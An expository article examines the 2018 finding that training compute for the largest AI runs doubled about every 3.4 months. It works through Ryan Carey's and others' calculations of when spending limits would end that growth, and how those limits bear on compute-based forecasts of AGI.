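# Spending limits on the 3.4-month doubling of AI training compute: the calculations of 2018 and 2019 and their use in forecasts

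## The 3.4-month doubling and how a spending limit is calculated

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. A training run is the single computation that produces the finished model, excluding the experiments that come before it. In May 2018 the AI laboratory OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2018 and 2019 several authors calculated how long this growth could continue before one run cost more than a company or a government could pay, and most estimated a few years.

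An estimate of this kind is a spending-limit calculation. It needs a spending ceiling, the most that a given actor is able or willing to spend on one training run. Compute-anchored forecasts predict when advanced AI will arrive from when enough compute to train it becomes affordable. Often the target is transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. These forecasts need a figure similar to the spending ceiling, the largest sum anyone would pay for a training run in each future year, which forecasters call willingness to spend. Two forecasters who agree about computer chips but disagree about this sum can reach quite different dates.

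### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, charted the training compute of 15 systems. The systems range from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the present wave of interest in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in 2017. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or roughly tenfold a year.

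The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Because training runs involve so many, OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data center, because they thought this number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. They picked well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to make an estimate. The chart therefore covers only the top end of the field. The same post lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than an image classifier from 2014 had used. The most expensive runs reach a spending limit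 first, so the top end is the right place to look for one. But 15 points is a small sample, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, later found slower growth in a larger one, with a doubling about every six months.

OpenAI had two ways of estimating the compute of a run, and AlexNet shows both. The more direct way is to count operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. A factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and a factor of 3 covers both the forward pass, in which the network computes an answer, and the backward pass, in which the training procedure works out how to correct it. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

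1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own figure is 0.0054, presumably because its inputs had more decimal places than the ones it printed.

Where a paper did not give enough detail for a count, OpenAI started from the hardware. AlexNet's developers had reported five to six days of training on two graphics cards (GPUs, chips built for video games that also suit neural networks). Each card had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed that training used about a third of the peak:

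2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The post works through both estimates for five systems.

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

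This is good agreement for estimates that OpenAI only aimed to get right within a factor of two or three. Some other points are rougher. The estimate for Google's translation system includes a multiplier of about 32, a guess at how much more computation the production version took. That version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, which makes 10 to 100 times the computation, and 32 is the geometric mean of that range. Errors of this size have little effect on the trend. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and a threefold error at either end adds or removes 1.6 of them, which would change the doubling time by about 0.3 months.

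The post originally gave that doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, copied the wording a day after publication in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). The copied caption gives the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4, so the later change looks like a corrected rounding error and not a new measurement. OpenAI also changed the doubling time it used for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. The first version used 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise over the period. The current version uses two years and gives a sevenfold rise.

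Correcting the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months makes little difference here. It raises annual growth from 10.8-fold to 11.5-fold. Calculations from 2018 tend to use the older figure, which shifts their answers by about a month.

### Why the growth had to come mostly from spending

The cost of a training run is its compute divided by price-performance, the amount of compute that one dollar buys. If compute grows 11-fold in a year and a dollar buys 25% more compute than it did a year earlier, the cost rises about ninefold.

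An improvement of a quarter a year was somewhat generous for the hardware of the time. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, an assessment from late 2017, found that the price-performance of GPUs was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Computing in general had improved much faster over the previous quarter century, tenfold every four years. Over the little more than five years that the 300,000-fold rise took, the GPU rate gives a two- or threefold improvement and the longer-run rate about 20-fold. Even the longer-run rate leaves a factor of 15,000 that better price-performance does not account for.

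Spending need not account for all of that remainder. The GPU figures leave out gains from chips designed for neural networks, such as Google's TPUs, and OpenAI counted high- and low-precision operations alike, although low-precision ones cost less. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) split the rise into Moore's law and a combined category of spending and parallelization. With a two-year doubling for Moore's law, hardware accounts for a factor of about 7 and the combined category for more than 40,000. They did not separate spending from parallelization because the number of chips a researcher can use in a fixed time is limited both by the budget and by how many chips can usefully work on one problem at once, which is a scientific question.

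According to OpenAI, most of the results it charted from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because software for training on many was uncommon. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods in 2016 and 2017 made it practical to use more chips for at least some applications. Some of the early growth therefore came from researchers learning to use hundreds of GPUs instead of a handful. Each additional chip still cost money, and this relatively inexpensive early increase could happen only once. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the trend primarily to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it could continue for several more years.

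### The formula

It is easiest to measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. Let *g* be the growth of compute in that unit and *h* the growth of price-performance. If the largest run costs *K* dollars today, then after *t* years the largest run on trend will cost

*K* × 10^((*g* − *h*) × *t*)

because compute has gone up by a factor of 10^(*g* × *t*) and the price of each operation has come down by a factor of 10^(*h* × *t*). Setting this equal to the spending ceiling *L* and solving for *t* gives

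years left = log10(*L* / *K*) ÷ (*g* − *h*)

The numerator is the number of tenfold steps between the present cost and the ceiling, and the denominator is the number of those steps the trend covers in a year. *g* is 3.61 (12 times the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time in months, so a 3.4-month doubling is 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. A tenfold gain in price-performance every ten years makes *h* 0.1, and one every four years makes it 0.25.

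Suppose the largest training run costs $1 million, compute grows tenfold a year, price-performance grows tenfold a decade, and nobody will pay more than $1 billion for a run. The cost can then rise three orders of magnitude before it reaches the limit. Compute grows one order of magnitude a year and price-performance grows 0.1, so the cost rises 0.9 a year and reaches the limit in 3 ÷ 0.9 = 3.3 years. The largest run would cost about $8 million after one year, $63 million after two and $500 million after three. At the limit, it would use about 2,150 times as much compute as the first run, for 1,000 times the money.

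If the ceiling should have been $10 billion, the number of steps rises from three to four and the answer from 3.3 years to 4.4. A tenfold error in the starting cost or a sudden tenfold drop in the price of chips would also change the answer by 1.1 years, and a factor of two would change it by four months. Two authors could therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about how much a government would pay and have forecasts only a little over two years apart.

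Errors in the growth rate matter much more. If compute doubles every six months, *g* falls to 0.6 and the same $1 billion limit is six years away, and if it doubles every ten months, the limit is more than eleven years away. Using the faster rate of price-performance growth, tenfold in four years, changes the original answer only from 3.3 years to 4.0. The result depends almost entirely on whether the trend in compute holds, which the formula assumes.

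The subtraction in the bottom line describes how costs behave. The research group Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of all three quantities. The November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the separate estimate of cost growth, even though the figures cover different periods. For GPUs over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports rates of 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, within the range available to authors in 2018.

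The ceiling in the formula is fixed, but real budgets grow. A ceiling tied to an economy growing 5% a year rises by only 0.02 orders of magnitude annually, which adds about a month to the example. If a company's revenue doubles every year and its ceiling rises with revenue, the formula's denominator falls by 0.3 and the 3.3 years become five.

Once spending reaches the ceiling and stays flat, compute continues to grow, but only as fast as price-performance. In the example, growth slows from tenfold a year to tenfold a decade. Progress in AI can also outpace compute, because a spending limit restricts the number of operations but doesn't prevent better methods from getting more out of each one. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018.

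### What counts as the cost of a run

The formula works only if the present cost and the ceiling measure the same thing, and "the cost of a training run" can mean several things. It can mean the capital expenditure, which is the money spent to buy lasting assets such as chips and data centers. Because the hardware is still useful after the run ends, the amortized cost counts only the value it loses during the run. A developer without its own chips pays a cloud company's rental price, which includes that company's margin. The cost of a whole project also includes the failed attempts and smaller experiments that came before the final run.

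*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares the cost of buying training hardware with its amortized cost, the share of the purchase price used up by a training run. It assumes that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, so a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year. A three-month run on new chips then uses up about 8% of the purchase price, and a one-month run under 3%. The paper therefore finds purchase costs 10 to 100 times higher than amortized costs. For GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, it estimates $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million in amortized hardware and energy for the final run.

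The last column of the table shows the error in the round-number example if an author uses one basis for the cost and another for the ceiling.

| Basis | Size relative to the amortized cost of the final run | Shift in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | 10 to 100 times | 1.1 to 2.2 years |
| Cloud rental | about 2 times | 4 months |
| Compute for the whole project | 1.2 to 4 times | 1 to 8 months |

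The ratios come from Cottier and colleagues and cover training runs between 2015 and 2023. In 2018 the gap between renting and owning looked much wider. AI Impacts had estimated that cloud computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing, and thought its price had roughly halved since.

Estimates of the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on OpenAI's chart, varied widely. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, collected several. DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but the company also used it for other projects. Renting Google's chips at the public price would also have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, or about $3 million for the final run. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions to buy,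 with a much lower amortized cost. Using $35 million instead of $3 million in the formula takes 1.2 years off the answer.

It is also not always clear where a project begins and ends. Neural Architecture Search, one of the 15 systems, trains many candidate networks to find a good design, and OpenAI's figure for it covers 12,800 of them. That single data point includes much of what another team would have called earlier experiments. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the post that accompanied Hernandez and Brown's paper, warns that such searches widen the gap between the cost of a final run and the total cost of development.

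A company's yearly budget, another possible ceiling, is broader still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, at cloud prices. The final run of GPT-4.5, a model from that period, cost roughly $400 million if we take the middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and rental price. Using the whole $5 billion as the ceiling for one run assumes that the company could give up every other model and experiment that year. In the round-number example, that assumption delays the limit by 1.2 years.

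## Ryan Carey's calculation of July 2018: at most 3.5 to 10 more years

About two months after OpenAI's post, AI Impacts published a guest article by Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, because after that nobody could afford the largest experiment. But 3.5 years would be long enough for a single experiment to reach the compute needed, by a mid-range estimate, to simulate a human brain for its first eighteen years.

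Carey put these values into the calculation:

| Input | Carey's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | tenfold every 0.97 years | OpenAI's original 3.5-month doubling |
| Growth of price-performance | tenfold every 4 to 12 years | AI Impacts' longer-run and recent trends |
| Cost of the largest experiment | $10 million | AlphaGo Zero |
| Ceiling for a company | $20 billion | yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google |
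| Ceiling for a government | $200 billion | 1% of US GDP |

With these inputs, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the US government for 5 to 6. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years.

The headline range runs from the shortest of these results, 3.5 years for a company buying chips that improve slowly, to the longest, 10 years for a government buying chips that improve quickly, with a thousandfold breakthrough as well. Without the breakthrough, the longest result is 6 years.

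Both rates for price-performance come from AI Impacts. The slow one, tenfold in 12 years, describes the best-value graphics cards on the benchmark site Passmark up to early 2017. The fast one comes from *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four earlier estimates of the longer-run trend. Some of these counted instructions rather than floating-point operations. For floating-point operations since the 1940s, AI Impacts preferred Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of tenfold every 7.7 years, which falls within Carey's range.

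### What AlphaGo Zero cost

Carey arrived at $10 million, the point where the ranges of two estimates meet. The first estimate starts from the $35 million that Hassabis gave for the hardware. Carey subtracted some of it for DeepMind's other projects, added costs such as electricity, and got $10 million to $30 million. The second starts from the $35 million rental price. Carey divided this by ten to reflect Google's own costs, which gave about $3 million. Including the experiments before the final run, the estimate was $3 million to $10 million.

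The hardware figure is uncertain. In October 2017, Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported Hassabis's estimate of $25 million for the hardware, which it described as just four of Google's TPU chips. Four chips can't have cost that much or done the training.

The rental figure needs some detective work, because DeepMind reported how many games AlphaGo Zero had played against itself but not how many machines had played them. A blog post from March 2018, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), works backwards from the games and arrives at the same $35 million as Carey. DeepMind's shorter experiment produced 4.9 million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. With an average of 211 moves in a game:

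4.9 million × 211 × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

Each machine had four TPUs, for a total of 6,380. At $6.50 an hour per TPU, three days would cost $3.0 million. The longer experiment ran for 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its network had twice as many layers, so the blog post's calculation doubles the time per move and gives a cost of $35.4 million.

This cost estimate may be four times too high. According to Google's announcement, quoted in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, the unit that rented for $6.50 contained four chips. If DeepMind meant single chips when it reported four TPUs in a machine, one rental unit would equal a whole machine. The 40-day run would then cost about $9 million at the public price, and under $1 million after Carey's tenfold discount.

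A different starting cost would not change the answer much. Spending would reach the limit seven or eight months later if the starting cost were $3 million, a little over a year later if it were $1 million, and six or seven months earlier if it were $30 million.

### The two ceilings

Amazon was spending $22.6 billion a year on research and development, and Google spent $16.6 billion in 2017. Carey rounded both to $20 billion and assumed a company could spend that much on one experiment. This is a generous ceiling, because the company would still have to pay salaries and develop other products. A company that could spend only a tenth of its research budget would reach its limit a little over a year sooner.

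To estimate a limit on government spending, Carey looked at what the United States had spent on its largest technical projects. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over three years, or nearly 1% of GDP in 1945, although this compares three years of spending with one year of output. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, during the Apollo program, at $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of that year's GDP of $815 billion. Carey supposed that the government could spend at most 1% of GDP, about $200 billion in 2018, on a single AI experiment.

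Carey notes that US spending on nuclear weapons as a whole was higher, at about 4.5% of GDP for several years after the Manhattan Project. With that share as the ceiling, the limit would be $900 billion, and the government would reach it eight to ten months later.

Carey did not predict the thousandfold improvement in hardware or attach a probability to it, but it shows how little even a very large surprise would change the result. A breakthrough equal to decades of ordinary progress in graphics cards adds only three or four years.

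### A slip in the algebra

The formula subtracts the growth of price-performance from the growth of compute, so both have to be in tenfold rises per year. With a 3.5-month doubling, compute takes 0.969 years to rise tenfold, so its rate is 1 ÷ 0.969, or 1.032 tenfold rises a year. Carey's footnotes use 0.969 itself as the rate. If price-performance improves tenfold in 12 years, or 0.083 tenfold rises a year, the time for cost to rise tenfold is:

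Carey: 1 ÷ (0.969 − 0.083) = 1.13 years

Corrected: 1 ÷ (1.032 − 0.083) = 1.05 years

If price-performance improves tenfold in four years, spending grows tenfold every 1.28 years, not every 1.39. Carey's estimates of the time until spending reaches the limits are therefore 7% to 9% too long.

| Who pays | Tenfold steps in cost | Carey's footnotes (years) | Corrected (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
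| Government, $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Government, with compute 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 8.2 to 10.2 | 7.7 to 9.3 |

The slip also shows up in the costs. In Carey's footnotes, the largest experiment grows 7,025-fold in the 3.73 years that a company can keep up with the trend. Over that time, the price of compute would roughly halve if price-performance improved tenfold every 12 years. An experiment that cost $10 million at the start would therefore cost about $34 billion at the end, well above the $20 billion at which growth was supposed to stop.

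The conclusion still holds, and the range of 3.5 to 10 years barely changes. Carey rounded the shortest result, 3.73 years, down to 3.5 in the text, and 3.5 is the correct value. The longest falls from about 10.2 years to 9.3.

But the error is small only because compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the number of years per tenfold rise was almost the same as the number of tenfold rises per year. If compute had doubled every six months, the same mistake would have given 0.63 years for cost to rise tenfold, when the right answer is 1.9 years.

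### Calendar dates

Carey gave durations but no dates. The calculation starts from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced on October 18, 2017. But Carey wrote in July 2018 of how many "more years" the trend could last, which suggests counting from then. The table gives dates counted from each starting point, using the corrected durations.

| Who pays | Counting from AlphaGo Zero | Counting from Carey's post |
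|---|---|---|
| Company | April 2021 to January 2022 | January to September 2022 |
| Government | May 2022 to April 2023 | January 2023 to January 2024 |
| Government, with compute 1,000 times cheaper | June 2025 to February 2027 | March 2026 to November 2027 |

Counting from AlphaGo Zero fits the formula better, because the formula needs the date at which the largest experiment cost $10 million. On the trend, the largest experiment by July 2018 would have used more than five times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and cost roughly $37 million to $49 million. Counting from July 2018 at $10 million means assuming that growth had paused for nine months and would then resume at the old rate.

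On either count, companies reach their spending limit first, between 2021 and 2022. This is sooner than Greg Brockman of OpenAI expected when he told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for another five years, a prediction Carey called bold.

Carey describes all these figures as "upper bounds" and says the trend could end sooner, suddenly or gradually, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people expected. So the calculation does not forecast that compute would keep doubling every 3.5 months until 2021, and it is compatible with the slowdown in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, which finds less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021. A trend that kept its pace beyond the last of these dates would count against Carey.

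However, these bounds hold only if the spending ceilings do. Nothing physical prevents a company from spending more than $20 billion, and if investors were willing to fund a $200 billion experiment, the company's limit would rise to the one Carey set for the government.

Carey also said that the trend could outlast the decade only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year, presumably because of some extremely powerful AI. This slightly overstates the requirement. Better price-performance provides part of the growth in compute, so an economy that grew six- to ninefold a year would be enough to hold the largest experiment at 1% of GDP. Both rates are so far outside experience that the slip in the algebra doesn't affect the argument. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* later cited Carey for the general point that spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many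 years.

### How much compute the trend would reach first

The second half of Carey's post compares the compute available at the spending limits with several estimates of how much might be needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a person. All the estimates are based on the brain or its evolution.

The simplest is the human-childhood milestone. Suppose an AI system learns as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Carey argued that if it also has enough compute to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, it should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old.

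How much compute that takes depends on what a simulation has to include. AI Impacts had collected estimates with a median of 10^18 operations a second. The lowest, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, was 3 × 10^13, and the highest, for a simulation detailed enough to track the molecules of the brain's metabolism, was 10^25. The median gives:

10^18 × 365 days × 18 years ÷ 10^15 ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

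AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860. Getting from there to 6.6 million takes a 3,500-fold increase, which the trend would deliver in 3.4 years.

Carey added a harder version, because AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, a person would need 285 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for 285 years instead of 18 takes about 16 times as much compute, which would take another 14 months to reach on the trend.

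The most demanding milestone comes from a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who considered repeating the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. This would require simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years, at anywhere from one to ten billion operations a second per neuron.

| Milestone | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Years after AlphaGo Zero, if the trend lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | already passed |
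| Childhood, median estimate | 6.6 million | 3.4 |
| 285 years of Go, median estimate | 104 million | 4.6 |
| Childhood, highest estimate | 6.6 × 10^13 | 10.2 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 4 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^31 | 18 to 27 |

With the corrected times, a company would reach its ceiling at 7.3 million to 42 million petaflop/s-days, depending on how fast chips improved, and a government would reach its ceiling at 89 million to 880 million. A company could reach the median childhood milestone, but if chips improved slowly, its ceiling would exceed the milestone by only 10%. If AlphaGo Zero had really cost $20 million, a company under the same assumptions would stop at about half the compute needed for the milestone.

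Another error in the footnotes has the opposite effect. Carey matched the median estimate to a simulation with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, a detailed model of how nerve cells fire, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1.2 million operations per second each. The product is 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of the 10^18 that Carey printed. With the smaller number, the childhood milestone drops to 0.8 million petaflop/s-days, which companies would easily pass after two and a half years.

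The corrected timing matters most for the 285-year milestone. With Carey's times, a company buying rapidly improving chips would reach 102 million petaflop/s-days, almost exactly what it needed. With the corrected times, it would reach less than half of that. A government would pass the milestone if chips improved quickly and narrowly miss it if they improved slowly.

Carey concluded that the trend would end before reaching the highest brain estimate. By the post's own figures, the longest scenario came very close, reaching 5.6 × 10^13 of the required 6.6 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. The corrected figure is 8 × 10^12, which is too low by a factor of eight. Carey thought that ordinary progress in chips would then take decades to close the gap. Without the special hardware it would take at least 19 years, but in the most favorable scenario, with the thousandfold breakthrough and chips still improving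 tenfold every four years, it would take less than four years.

No scenario provides enough compute to repeat evolution. Even the version that needs the least compute would take hundreds of millions of times more than a government could buy at its spending limit with the special hardware. If the compute it could buy grew tenfold every four years, closing that gap would take another 35 years.

### Why a trend with so little time left mattered

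If spending stayed at $10 million, the whole 3,500-fold increase in compute needed to reach the median childhood milestone would have to come from better chips. That would take 14 years at the faster rate of price-performance improvement and 43 at the slower one. With rising budgets, it would take 3.4 years. A compute-anchored forecast that ignored the growth in spending could therefore be wrong by decades about when a given amount of compute would become available, even though that growth could last only a few years.

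The end of the trend matters for the same reason. A company that stopped just short of a milestone would have to wait for cheaper chips. For example, getting from the $20 billion ceiling to the 285-year milestone would take another year and a half if price-performance improved tenfold every four years, and about 14 years if it did so every 12 years.

However, the childhood milestone assumes not just enough compute but also an algorithm that learns as well as a brain does, which the compute trend does not provide. Estimates of how much compute the brain uses also differ by a factor of 300 billion, far more than the total increase that Carey thought anyone could afford. If the lowest estimate is right, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough compute for AGI, and the obstacle was something other than compute.

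Carey thought AGI was probably easier than repeating evolution, because human designers would provide most of the learning algorithm and a computer would not have to discover it from scratch. He was much less sure about the 285-year milestone. It might be too low, because learning to do everything a person can do ought to take more examples than learning Go. But it might also be too high, because AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which studied human games, needed only about a tenth as many examples. Simulating a brain may also take more computation than is needed to reproduce what it computes. Carey did not try to put a date on AGI.

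The post offers a rough test that needs no estimate of the brain's computing power. AlphaGo Zero came about five years after AlexNet (Carey, counting back from 2018, made it six) and used 300,000 times as much compute. Carey asked whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. On Carey's count, anyone who thinks AGI is further away than that should expect it to take more than six years. The test is more demanding than it looks, because a company could not afford a second 300,000-fold increase. On the corrected figures, a company could increase compute between 3,900-fold and 23,000-fold before its spending reached $20 billion. Only a government could pay for the full increase, and only if chips improved at close to the faster rate.

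Other writers cited the milestones as a reason not to dismiss the trend even though it was about to end. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what would follow if AI systems overtook the brain's compute before growth stopped. In AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel leaned toward a more pessimistic reading of OpenAI's chart but acknowledged that estimates like those in Carey's post were one way to argue for the optimistic reading.

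## Other answers in 2018 and 2019: OpenAI, Ben Garfinkel, John Crox and Facebook's head of AI

Carey based the ceilings on research budgets and GDP. Two months earlier, Amodei and Hernandez had briefly mentioned a much higher ceiling, the $1 trillion that the world spends on computer hardware each year. They thought this put absolute limits far away and that the trend could last "several more years".

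### OpenAI's several more years

In dollars, that limit was indeed a long way off. If the hardware for the largest run of May 2018 cost $5 million, in the middle of OpenAI's range, $1 trillion was 200,000 times as much. But a factor of 200,000 is only 5.3 tenfold steps, and the trend covered almost one a year:

5.3 ÷ (1.06 − 0.10) ≈ 5.5 years, if price-performance improves tenfold in ten years

5.3 ÷ (1.06 − 0.25) ≈ 6.5 years, if it improves tenfold in four years

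If the trend had continued, a single training run would have cost as much as the world's yearly hardware budget by late 2023 or late 2024. A run costing 1% of that budget, or $10 billion, was 3.4 to 4.1 years away, about as far off as Carey's limit for companies.

Amodei and Hernandez had several reasons to expect more growth. Companies used most of their neural-network compute for inference (running finished models), so they could move those chips to training or afford to buy many more. Moving chips would help only once, though. If inference took two-thirds of a company's chips, moving them all to training would triple its training compute, which is five months of growth on the trend. Startups were also designing chips for AI, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. Researchers could also combine their methods for using many chips at once, for example by searching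 through many network designs and training each on many processors. That would remove a technical obstacle to larger runs without reducing the cost of the chips.

They concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it would continue.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on June 26, 2018 (transcript published as *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for five years on proven hardware, without breakthroughs such as quantum or optical computing. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasts 800 years. After five more years of growth, it would last 100 million years.

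The battery example shows that Brockman meant the full rate. An increase from 800 years to 100 million is 125,000-fold, and five years of 3.5-month doublings gives 145,000-fold. Later in the hearing he spoke of about ten orders of magnitude, which is roughly the sum of the 300,000-fold rise (5.5) and another five years at the same pace (5.2). In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he claimed only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years, which much slower growth would satisfy.

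At the two rates used above, chips would become 3 to 18 times better value over five years, so the spoken version's 145,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the cost by 8,000 to 46,000. A run on $5 million of hardware would grow into one on $41 billion to $230 billion by mid-2023. For it to stay within Carey's $20 billion, the compute a dollar buys would have had to roughly double every year. Brockman had some hope of better chips, since OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups. But in his written statement he attributed the growth to faster computers and better ways of using many at once, and left out the willingness to pay that Amodei and Hernandez had included.

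At the hearing, Brockman discussed AGI rather than budgets. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he thought it could come so much sooner than the Government Accountability Office did. The office's chief scientist, Tim Persons, had just testified that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. Brockman answered that as long as compute kept growing at this rate, nobody could make confident projections, so nobody could rule AGI out. Persons replied that human intelligence was hard to define and harder to imitate, an objection that doesn't depend on the price of compute.

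In November 2019, OpenAI added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed the slower growth to limits on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments. A two-year doubling is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 for improvements in price-performance. So for half a century, better and cheaper computers could have supplied nearly all the growth while budgets stayed roughly flat.

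The addendum no longer gave a number of years. OpenAI now said it was "very uncertain" about future compute, though it still saw many reasons why the trend could continue. It also suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research needed so much compute that it was becoming expensive.

### Garfinkel's argument for a slowdown

Ben Garfinkel, who like Carey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the more natural conclusion from OpenAI's chart was that progress would soon slow down. Most readers had taken the chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. Garfinkel's post appeared on the AI Impacts blog in December 2018, and he revised it slightly the following February.

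Garfinkel argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realized, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase in compute brings and how long the growth could last. He based the second point on Carey's calculation. If compute is also one of the main causes of progress, as OpenAI supposed, then progress should slow fairly soon unless something important changes, and AI should be less advanced at that point than people expected.

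Suppose someone had assumed that the compute behind the best-known systems followed Moore's law, doubling every 18 months. Over the period of OpenAI's chart, it would have grown 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings, and they would have credited those doublings with all the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Compute actually doubled 18.2 times, so each doubling contributed about a fifth as much as they thought.

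With flat spending, compute would double only a tenth to a quarter as often. If progress depended on the number of doublings, it would slow by the same factor.

Garfinkel supported this reading by comparing AI with other research fields. In drug development, spending has grown exponentially and the technology has improved, but the rate of progress has stayed flat. The industry calls this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) and treats it as a problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by Bloom and colleagues that Garfinkel also cited, raises similar worries about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. On AI Impacts, he asked anyone who wanted to treat AI differently to give clear and compelling reasons.

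One possible reason is that the inputs differ somewhat. Eroom's law concerns spending across a whole industry with large budgets, while OpenAI's chart follows the largest single projects, which had grown from two graphics cards to a few million dollars of hardware. By Carey's figures, a large company could still spend a thousand times more. The comparison is therefore better evidence that returns had been low than that the money was about to run out.

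Garfinkel allowed for one exception, an argument in three steps. First, someone estimates the compute needed to match the human brain, using evidence unrelated to recent AI progress. Second, they show that this much compute will become available before the trend hits its limit. Third, they show that having that compute would be nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what people do. If all three steps worked, the OpenAI data would mean that AI will reach the threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten.

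Garfinkel thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing. Even if someone did, he thought, the data would mostly shift the timelines of people who already believed in near-term AGI, and would give everyone else little reason to start believing in it. But his example of five years instead of ten is a smaller change than Carey's numbers imply. In Carey's calculations, growing budgets brought the median childhood milestone forward by at least a decade, so someone who accepted the first and third steps would have had to change their forecast by as much.

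He added that OpenAI's data covers only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the chart provides little information about the future.

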